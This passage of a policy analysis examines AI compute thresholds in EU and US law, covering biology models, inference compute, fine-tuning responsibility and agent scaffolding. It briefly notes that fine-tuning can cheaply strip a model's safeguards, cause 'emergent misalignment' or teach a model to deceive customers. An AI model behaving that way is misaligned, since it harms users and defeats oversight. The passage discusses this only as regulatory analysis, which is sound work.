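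Researchers disagree about how much the tools add to the danger. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven stages of a biological attack easier, though they called this judgement subjective. They also cite Peppin and others, who consider today's tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The US National Academies, in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found that biology models still had limited ability to predict how pathogens cause disease. The ratings show that some tools deserve a closer look, but they don't show that the tools have made an attack likely.

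### Expert users and DNA screening

The best argument for leaving these models out of AI law is that few people could misuse them. Halstead wrote in 2024 that novices were unlikely to succeed with them, because using them takes both scientific knowledge and programming skill. A chatbot that explains things to anyone could plausibly help far more people do harm.

However, the argument is about the number of possible attackers, while the main worry about biology models is how much harm a skilled attacker could do. Halstead himself thinks some tools could make attacks deadlier than anything possible today. The skill barrier also may not last. Zakaria argues that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biology tool to a general-purpose model that can plan and reason. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also discusses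 this combination. Halstead expects the AI Act to cover a single model that merges the two. If a language model only operates a separate biology tool, the tool's status under the Act doesn't change.

Another argument is that governments should control the materials. A design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and most people who want custom DNA order it from a company, which can check the customer and the sequence before filling the order. This screening works regardless of how much compute went into the design, and it also stops people who never used AI. Halstead, who takes the risk from biology models seriously, wants it to be mandatory.

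Biden's order went partway towards this. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* describes the order's screening requirement as applying to federally funded biological research, which left out privately funded work. Trump revoked that part of the order along with the biology threshold. Not all DNA companies screen their orders, so a determined buyer can look for one that doesn't. Halstead adds that screening would have to improve as the models do, since future tools might produce designs unlike any known pathogen.

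Mandatory screening would probably reduce the danger more than a revived 10^23 threshold, which would cover few models and, if it resembled the original, only require their developers to file reports. But DNA companies see only orders, so screening can't alert a government to a new tool that deserves attention before its developer puts it online. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends nine measures, which include protecting biological tools and datasets and disrupting access to the materials for a weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

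## Can computation at the time of use replace training compute?

A general-purpose model can also stay below a threshold because its developer used less compute for training and lets users use more for each answer. The extra inference compute can greatly improve answers, but no law counts it towards a threshold. If it could replace training compute without limit, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^27, and training compute would no longer identify the most capable models.

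### How extra compute improves an answer

Generating ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much compute. A model can use the extra tokens to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps it split a hard problem into parts and correct its own mistakes. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made this approach widely known, and developers now call such systems reasoning models.

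Users can also run a model many times on the same problem and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a programming problem once in a thousand attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^k

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing a correct program on each attempt, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one correct program, and five thousand give more than 99 per cent. But something has to recognise the correct one. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) uses results from AlphaCode, a model that writes programs. Success kept rising with more attempts when a computer could check every one, but levelled off when a filter had to pick ten to submit, because the filter didn't always pick the best ones. More attempts also don't help if the model is too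 weak ever to produce a correct program.

A third method is search, in which a program uses the model to suggest possible next steps, explores the promising ones and abandons the rest. Game-playing systems have worked this way for years. In the board game Hex, Villalobos and Atkinson found that weaker systems needed a bit more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of extra search to make up for one order less training. Strong systems needed only 1.1 orders of extra search to make up for 1.6 orders less training. Near perfect play, extra search could no longer replace training, because the best systems needed both.

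### Reasoning training does count

Developers have to train a model to use a long chain of reasoning well, mostly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The EU and the three states count this training towards their thresholds. But they count every operation equally, even though the first reasoning models gained far more per operation from reasoning training than they would have from further pre-training.

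Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same base model with reasoning training and more inference compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, although the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because part of the gain came from the extra inference compute, which doesn't count towards a threshold. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, went from 10 to 71 per cent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

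Reasoning training has since taken up a larger share of total training compute, though not at every company. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million, or about 0.2 per cent. That stage distilled reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, so most of the work had already been done in training those models. R1's own share was about 20 per cent. In July 2025 xAI said that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. That was reportedly about as much as Grok 4's pre-training used. In February 2026 the software company Cursor claimed in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that post-training took more compute than the base model's pre-training, but it gave no figures for either. But pre-training still took most of the chip-hours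 for the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), and post-training lasted about nine days.

Reinforcement learning's share of chip time is larger than its share of operations. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20 per cent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that splits its chip time equally between the two performs twice as many operations in pre-training as in reinforcement learning.

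As developers use more compute for reasoning training, more models will cross the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train, so its developer could have added 6.7 × 10^24 operations of post-training, about twice as many, before reaching the EU threshold. A model could become much more capable within that margin, but continued growth in post-training would eventually exceed it. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that OpenAI would return to using more total training compute once it learned to scale post-training productively.

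The base model's quality also limits what reasoning training can do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes small models that learned from records of human games and then practised solving puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pre-training still did better after training on worked examples of reasoning. The largest pre-training run took only 6.5 × 10^19 operations, so the result may not hold for commercial models.

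### Ord's two arguments

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord made the best-known case that inference undermines these laws. Early in 2025 it seemed that developers were getting modest returns from pre-training models much larger than GPT-4, while o1 improved when it spent more compute on each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considered what would happen if most of the growth in compute went into answering users. He proposed a rule of thumb, in which OOM stands for orders of magnitude:

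effective OOM = OOM of pre-training + 0.7 × OOM of extra inference

A model pre-trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would therefore perform like one trained with 10^26.8. The 0.7 is roughly the middle of a range from 0.5 to 1, so the equivalent training compute could be from 10^26 to 10^28. Across that range, a model at a tenth of the European threshold would match one at or above the American threshold.

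Ord didn't think this would happen for every task at once. He expected someone to multiply compute by a very large factor, such as 100,000, for a few important problems. He acknowledged that many techniques stop helping long before that point, although OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. His first version said that inference scaling threatened to "break" the approach of regulating by training compute. In the revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), he wrote only that it "complicates" the approach, and added that the most capable models would probably still be those that used large amounts of compute.

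His second argument concerns inference inside the developer's laboratory. A developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Its network guided a search through possible moves, the developers trained the network to predict the search's results, and the improved network guided a better search. The final system had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players. Without search it reached 3,055, about the level of a professional.

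It isn't known whether language models can improve in this way. Unlike a game of Go, an essay or a research plan doesn't end in a clear win or loss. Ord warned that the process might plateau quickly or take years of engineering, and in October 2025 he noted that no laboratory had yet been seen to make it work for language models.

The thresholds should deal better with this second possibility, because the EU counts compute that produces private training data. If a developer keeps training the same weights, every round adds to the total. But a developer that starts each round with fresh weights could argue that the previous model was a parent model used for distillation, whose training the Commission's guidelines exclude. The count would then start again each round. Ord also points out that the AI Act requires oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market. A company could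 therefore improve its best model in private for some time. California's law partly covers this by requiring large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

### What inference can buy

Ord's rule gives one rate for everything, but the earlier work he drew on found that the rate depends on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much inference compute it takes to save a given amount of training compute at the same performance:

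| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and harmless failures, such as coding and formal proofs | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, since a model can't deduce a fact it never learned. The last row is the most dramatic but the least certain, because Villalobos and Atkinson extrapolated it well beyond their data and found that, on an easier set of mathematics problems, further attempts eventually stopped helping.

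*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives similar rates, with two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute usually saving about two orders of training compute, and five to six saving three to four in mathematics and coding. The figures come from the 2023 work, so they don't independently confirm it. The paper also applies the first rate to tasks in general, while the 2023 work reserved it for tasks with a suitable structure. In its worked example, an increase in inference compute per request from 10^11 to 10^15 operations is described as three orders of magnitude, when it is four.

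A larger weakness of the 2023 rates is that Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to fit a curve for chains of reasoning, which became the main method a year later. The curves they did fit were for search, repeated attempts and changes in model size.

Villalobos and Atkinson did, however, describe a pattern that later evidence supports. On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that give the same performance form an L-shaped curve. In the bend, a developer can use less of one kind of compute and more of the other. To the left of the bend, the curve becomes almost vertical, because below a certain amount of training no amount of inference makes up the difference. To the right, it flattens, because even a very well-trained model needs some compute to answer. They expected the useful part of the bend to cover one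 or two orders of magnitude for most methods, and three or four at most when methods are combined. Epoch AI has since also said that the trade-off works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

Small models with extended reasoning can outperform models fourteen times larger at standard settings, according to Caparelli Piochi's poster *The Inference Gap*. This is a better example of inference compute replacing training compute than DeepSeek-R1, a popular example that the poster also cites. *The Inference Gap* reports that R1 matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations of training, well below the European threshold. But o1 also reasons at length, so extra inference can't explain how R1 caught up with it. More efficient training is a likelier explanation.

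### The evidence from 2026

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's arguments on reasoning models and others, using published test results from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Barnett mentored him on the project, which he did during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wants an international agreement based on training-compute thresholds. For each of four benchmarks, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens a model generated over the whole test. He then averaged the ten best scores in each band and repeated this for models with different amounts of training compute.

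In every half-year of releases he examined, average scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Newer models generally kept improving up to a higher number of tokens. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. He concluded that reaching the highest scores still takes a lot of compute, both in training and at the time of use.

His estimate of the exchange rate comes from GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent on the whole test, and models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. He reports this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one order of training. His own numbers give a lower figure:

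log10(1,600,000 / 111,300) ≈ 1.16

The smaller models used about 14 times as many tokens, while a rate of 1.4 would mean 25 times. The corrected rate is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two, but it means that replacing training compute takes somewhat less inference compute than he says.

Replacing training compute with inference may take even less compute than this, because he counted tokens, not operations. If developers scale model size and data equally as training compute grows, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters and uses about a third of the operations per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only about 4.5 times the compute. But each group contains models of different ages. If the models trained with 10^24 operations were newer on average, better methods would account for some of the apparent benefit of inference.

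Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b avoids the problem of age, because OpenAI released both models on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute. (Epoch AI estimates 5.5 × 10^23 for the smaller model, nearly double the figure in the earlier table, and 4.9 × 10^24 for the larger.) Users can set both models to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every setting, but that the benefit of extra tokens varied widely. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer service and tool use, the smaller model gained more.

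The larger model tended to gain more from extra inference compute on harder benchmarks, where the smaller model was also furthest behind. This may make it harder to replace training with inference on difficult work. The pattern is only suggestive, since each rate of improvement comes from two settings of each model.

The study measures how a model's score changes as a single run through a test gets longer. It doesn't cover the method that worked best in 2023, which was running a model thousands of times and checking the results. The plateaus it found are therefore evidence against Ord's example, in which longer reasoning lets a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27, but they don't show that repeated attempts would fail on problems whose answers are easy to check.

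Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about Ord's second argument. Developers increasingly train small models for longer to make them cheap to run. The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index has also fallen, at a median rate of 73-fold a year, though his estimates vary enormously with the method. Both trends make it cheaper to generate long reasoning for use as training data. But both could also arise if companies only wanted to offer customers a lower price, and he admits that he can't tell from his data whether anyone is running the loop that Ord described.

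### What a 10^24 model could match, and the cost

Token prices can convert the exchange rates into dollars. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations normally gives answers of about 1,000 tokens, Ord's rough figure for models at the level of GPT-4. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists a price of $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2.5, a coding model that Cursor built on an open-weight Chinese model. At that price, a normal answer costs a quarter of a cent.

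| Task and source of the rate | Equivalent training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per answer | Price per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, Ruiloba Portilla | 10^25 | 14,000 | 4 cents |
| Most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson | 10^25 | 10,000–100,000 | 3–25 cents |
| Step-by-step reasoning, Villalobos and Atkinson | 10^26 | 100,000–1 million | $0.25–2.50 |
| Any task, Ord's example | Nearly 10^27 | 10 million | $25 |
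| Cheaply checked problems, Villalobos and Atkinson | 10^27–10^28 | 100 million–1 billion | $250–2,500 |

Somebody who runs the model on rented chips might pay less. A model of this size uses around 10^11 operations per token if its developer balanced model size and training data, so Ord's 10 million tokens take about 10^18 operations, a millionth of the compute used to train the model. An H100 running at 10 per cent of its peak speed takes 2.8 hours to do that, which costs under $6 at $2 an hour.

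The table is for a model that starts with short answers. A reasoning model that already generates 10,000 tokens per answer has used up part of the available gain, so multiplying its compute by another hundred will improve it less than the table suggests. The last two rows also require performance to keep improving that far, which the 2026 evidence makes doubtful for a single long chain of reasoning.

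### Mass use and rare tasks

Commercial services can't use the lower rows of this table for ordinary questions. Villalobos and Atkinson give the example of 300 million people each asking one question a day. At a quarter of a cent per answer, the service costs $750,000 a day. With 14 times the tokens, it costs nearly $11 million a day, and with Ord's multiple of 10,000, $7.5 billion. Chips are also a limit, since a company that uses 100 times as much compute on each answer can give only a hundredth as many answers with the same chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page summarises an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

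For mass use, inference can plausibly replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. That matters legally because the European threshold is one order of magnitude above 10^24, and the American threshold is one order above the European. But it doesn't let small models overtake the leading ones, whose developers can also use more inference compute. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced models should therefore still cover most of them.

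The objection is much stronger when someone needs only a few answers. A criminal group that wants one working cyberattack could afford $2,500 for a single problem. It could also download an open-weight model below the thresholds, so no company would see what it was doing. Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as one of the few practical tasks where answers might be easy to check, since an attacker can try each attempt on a private copy of the target's software. Their highest exchange rate might apply to hacking, provided the model succeeds at least occasionally.

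Ord worries about chemical and biological weapons for the same reason, because an attacker needs good answers to only a few questions. But checking those answers may take slow and hazardous experiments. An attacker could still use longer reasoning, which would probably save one or two orders of magnitude of training compute instead of three or four.

Developers can afford to run an expensive version of a model for their own research long before they could offer it to the public, as Villalobos and Atkinson predicted. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice requires developers of models in the strictest tier to take inference compute into account. Otherwise, a test that limits the model to short answers could miss a skill that appears when it reasons for longer.

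As prices fall, computation that was affordable only for rare tasks can also become affordable for mass use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025 the model o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. If that trend continued, an answer that costs $25 today would cost between 25 cents and a dollar in two years. Much of the saving comes from better-trained models, so someone who kept using the same model would save less.

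Ord thinks inference will also become more important because developers have little room left to scale up reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he calculates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the gain that 100 times as much inference provides. Epoch AI replies that he read this from a few points on OpenAI charts with no numbers on one axis, and that better algorithms can more than double the return on reinforcement learning. If Ord is right, more of the future growth in compute will happen after training, where it doesn't count towards any threshold. If reinforcement learning keeps producing gains, developers will do more of it, and their total training compute will rise towards the thresholds.

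## Who is responsible when a covered model is fine-tuned?

A developer's own post-training counts towards the model's compute total, but other people can also train the model further after its release, for example to match a company's writing style or add medical knowledge. The original developer never tested how the resulting derivative model behaves. Under the EU AI Act, an outsider can modify a covered model a great deal before taking on any duties as its provider. The American state laws barely address outsiders' modifications.

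### Small changes with large effects

Pre-training gives a model most of its skills, and fine-tuning mainly affects which of them it uses and how. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research suggesting that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. But it can make a model much better at particular tasks. In one case they mention, a different mix of training exercises drastically improved results on some tasks using between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the pre-training compute.

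Fine-tuning can also make a model more dangerous, and people can cheaply train away its safeguards. Hacker and Holweg warn in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", a significant and unexpected change in a model's behaviour. They reject the assumption that a small dataset means a small change in risk.

If a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 10,000 customer-service conversations of 1,000 tokens each, the run takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations by the usual formula, less than a millionth of the model's original training compute. The number is the same whether the conversations teach the model to help customers or to deceive them. Compute is at least a rough guide to general capability for a first training run, but in a short fine-tuning run the choice of examples matters far more than the number of operations.

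### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act mentions that people may modify general-purpose models into new ones, but doesn't say when the modifier becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission filled this gap in its guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat this as likely when the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is:

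(3.8 × 10^25) / 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP

For Llama, the one-third line is higher than the systemic-risk threshold itself. A company that trains a new model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission and meet the strictest duties. If it uses the same amount of compute to fine-tune Llama, it stays below the one-third line and normally has no duties as a provider, although the resulting model took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train in total. At the speed Meta's engineers achieved and $2 per chip-hour, the company could spend almost $18 million before reaching the line.

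If the modifier can't reasonably be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The table applies both versions of the rule to models of different sizes.

| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | One third of that | Fallback if the figure were unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
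| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

For a model the size of Grok 4, the fallback limit is one-fiftieth of the ordinary limit. Two companies could therefore make the same change to equally large models, and only the one whose supplier kept its training compute secret would become a provider. A modifier without that figure has a good reason to estimate it.

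The Commission set the limit as a share of the original training compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, and it wanted to treat modifications equally whatever the number of parameters. If the modifier trains all of the parameters, a third of the compute means a third as many tokens as in the original training. The limit is therefore neutral about model size, but it gives more leeway to modify a model that was trained on more data. For example, two of the small models in the Commission's own annex have 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters. A modifier could train the first on 12 trillion more tokens before reaching the limit but the second on only 1.1 trillion, because the smaller model's developer had used much more data.

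### Just above and just below the line

The duties of a modifier that crosses the threshold depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, summarise the new training data and apply a copyright policy to it. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the strict duties. For Llama, a modifier using 1.28 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.26 × 10^25 goes from having no provider duties to having to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

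Hacker and Holweg explain that under a second test in the Commission's draft guidelines, a modifier would also have become a provider if its training took the combined total past 10^25 operations for the first time. The final guidelines omit this test. Someone could now add 2.5 × 10^24 operations to Qwen2.5-72B, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25, and stay below the one-third threshold. The Alibaba researchers who trained the original wouldn't be responsible for the extra training either. The gap is fairly narrow because it affects only original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. With a smaller original, taking the total past 10^25 requires adding more than a third of the original compute.

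Hacker and Holweg supported the dropped test because it stopped companies from avoiding the strict tier by dividing a model's development among themselves. Companies can still divide the work on models above the threshold. If one company adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations to Llama and a second adds another 1.2 × 10^25 to the result, neither has exceeded a third of the original training compute, but together they have added almost two-thirds. The guidelines don't explain how to treat such a chain.

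The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a smaller modification had changed a model significantly. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests this is unlikely, since it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, another FAQ from the Commission's AI Office ties responsibility to both how much the model was modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the guidelines never clearly define a "model", so it remains uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

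The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently exceed the one-third limit and calls its rule "primarily forward-looking", but more may soon exceed it. Cursor says it used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than the pre-training took. A company that did the same with another developer's model would be well over the limit. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that suppliers and customers address the possible shift of responsibility in their contracts.

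### What the original developer still owes

The one-third rule never applies to the original developer. According to Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the final version treats all of a developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Under the preliminary approach described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a developer that used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations to modify its own model would have created a distinct model. Under the final guidelines, the developer must keep its documentation current and, for a systemic-risk model, keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model is in use, even if it calls a new version a minor update.

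The original developer's responsibility for changes that outsiders make is less clear. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that smaller modifications are at least partly foreseeable, and that the original developer should therefore consider them in its risk assessment. The guidelines don't state this as a rule.

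A developer that keeps its model's weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through its online service can reduce the risk by inspecting their training data or refusing the job. Under the guidelines, the developer may count as the one modifying the model, rather than the customer, because it controls the weights.

Developers keep their legal duties even if they give up this control by publishing the weights. The open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so Meta will owe the full set of duties for Llama 3.1 405B from August 2027. Some of these duties are poorly suited to an open-weight model. Protecting the weights from theft achieves little when anyone can download them, and Meta may never learn of an incident involving a copy on someone else's computer. Meta's best opportunity to reduce the risk from modifications was before release, when it could test how the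 model behaved after further training and then decide whether to publish it.

If somebody cheaply fine-tunes a model trained with less than 10^25 operations for a dangerous purpose, the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require that person or the original developer to test the result unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. Other laws may still apply. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model can count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and so be liable for its defects. People harmed in an accident could then be compensated, but this liability wouldn't require anyone to tell a regulator about the model beforehand.

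### Fine-tuning in the American laws

President Biden's executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 counts it when a developer keeps training its own model, so a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model after another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

On the most natural reading of SB 53, an outsider who downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds a small amount of training has not "trained" a frontier model, and so has no duties under the statute, however much the model's behaviour changes. New York and Illinois copied this wording, so the same reading applies there. None of the three laws has an equivalent of the one-third rule, which would at least identify the largest modifications.

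The vetoed SB 1047 did have a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A modified version of a covered model would have become a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Meta's speed, that many operations cost about $42 million, so at first the cost test would rarely have excluded a model that met the compute threshold. The bill called lighter modifications "covered model derivatives", a category that also included exact copies and copies combined with other software.

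SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning was fixed at 3 × 10^25 operations, while the EU's rises with the compute used to train the original model. The two are close for an original model of 10^26 operations, where the EU's would be 3.3 × 10^25, but they diverge as models grow. For a model the size of Grok 4, the EU's would be 1.7 × 10^26. SB 1047 also appeared to count fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that somebody could therefore have started with a model of 10^25 operations and trained it much further without the extra compute counting.

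### Merged and enlarged models

Developers can also make a derivative by merging models, for example by averaging the weights of several versions. Merging takes very little compute, but the EU requires the total to include the compute used to train all the weights that went into the result. A developer that merges two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 operations must therefore report 1.2 × 10^25 and notify the Commission. If an outsider does the merging, the guidelines don't specify whether the modification includes the compute used to train the second model, which would put the outsider far above one third, or only the trivial amount used for averaging.

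A developer can enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and then continuing to train it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76 per cent less compute than training the larger model from scratch. With a 76 per cent saving, a model that would normally take 2 × 10^25 operations might take 4.8 × 10^24. They want regulators to adjust for the saving, so that the law treats the enlarged model like an equally capable one trained from scratch. The EU counts the compute used to train the smaller model, since its weights are reused, but doesn't adjust for the saving.

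### The 15 per cent proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a rule for the executive order that would have ignored routine fine-tuning but counted disguised retraining. Fine-tuning would count towards 10^26 only if it took more than 15 per cent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They based the figure on a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They wanted the loss to fall by 2 per cent, which they considered large enough to distinguish from random variation. The compute required is:

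0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

So a model needs 14.4 per cent more compute, rounded up to 15, for a detectable improvement. By the same scaling law, a third more compute, the EU's threshold, would reduce loss by about 4 per cent.

Their worked example is wrong. They claim that under this rule a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would reach the American threshold of 10^26, but adding 15 per cent brings it to only about 1.7 × 10^25. The model would have to start at about 8.7 × 10^25. They may have confused the original model's compute with the amount of fine-tuning, since 1.5 × 10^25 is 15 per cent of 10^26. They also use the wrong figure to argue that enforcement would be practical, counting fewer than ten developers with models above it. With the correct starting point, the rule would have affected even fewer.

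Trump revoked the order soon afterwards, and the state laws count all of a developer's fine-tuning, so the proposal no longer serves its original purpose. A regulator could still use 15 per cent as a stricter version of the EU's test for outsiders. For Llama, the limit would fall from 1.27 × 10^25 operations to 5.7 × 10^24, which is about $8 million of computing. That would catch more attempts to build a stronger general model from someone else's. It would not catch cheap fine-tuning for a harmful purpose, because the 15 per cent comes from a measure of general improvement.

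### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

A regulator could instead compare how the model behaves before and after the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do this. The direct way is to test both versions and compare their capabilities, or compare their answers question by question. The other takes fewer resources and predicts the difference from facts about the modification, such as the fine-tuning method and the amount of data and compute. Researchers would first need to test which of those facts predict a change in behaviour.

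This approach could cover a short fine-tuning run that greatly changed a model and exempt a long one that changed little. It would also exempt purely technical changes, such as faster software that produces the same answers. But Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose how large a difference should make a model new, which they consider a matter of law and policy. And if a model became much better at one dangerous task but stayed the same at everything else, an average across many tests could hide the change a regulator cares about most.

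The original developer also can't easily work out in advance how much fine-tuning is safe. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that reliably bounds how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Someone would therefore have to test each modified version, which is expensive.

Hacker and Holweg propose a compromise that keeps the one-third rule but adds "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the compute limit or the review revealed major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the review, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. This addresses the right problem and takes less effort than full testing, but it relies on modifiers to review their own work honestly, and those with the worst intentions are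 the least likely to do so.

### The case against regulating modifiers directly

Any duty on modifiers could apply to a very large number of people. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama alone, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Most are probably harmless. A hobbyist or small business can't be expected to run the safety tests of a large AI company, and a regulator couldn't read 80,000 reports.

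*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) accepts that modifiers can increase risk, but recommends that governments start by giving modifiers voluntary guidance and requiring the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. It doesn't rule out regulating modifiers directly, and it discusses criteria for limiting such regulation to a subset of them. Hacker and Holweg make a related economic argument for placing duties on the original developer, which usually has the most technical ability to add safeguards and can add them once for everyone who builds on the model.

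A duty on the original developer works well while the developer controls access. With open weights, it can influence only what the developer does before release, and a strict version could amount to a ban on releasing some models. A duty on modifiers wouldn't stop a criminal who fine-tunes a model in private, but it could be enforced against a company that openly sells a heavily modified one. The EU's rule targets such companies, but the one-third limit lets them make very large changes before it applies.

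## Does agent software add capability that the thresholds do not count?

A company can improve a model's results without further training by writing better software around it, called scaffolding or a harness. This software leaves the weights unchanged, so it adds nothing to the training compute that the EU and the American states count. In several tests from 2026, better scaffolding raised scores by 20 to 37 percentage points, although extra inference compute explains part of some of those gains.

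### What the software does

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Suppose a user asks for a bug in a program to be fixed. The scaffolding, which is the software around the model, sends it the request and a list of tools, such as a web search or a command line. The model replies with a command, and the scaffolding runs it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffolding stops it. A basic version can be short. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes a coding agent with roughly 100 lines of Python.

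Longer jobs need memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The scaffolding can keep notes in files or replace the oldest part of the conversation with a summary, which developers call compaction. It can also check the work by running tests on a program or having another copy of the model look for mistakes.

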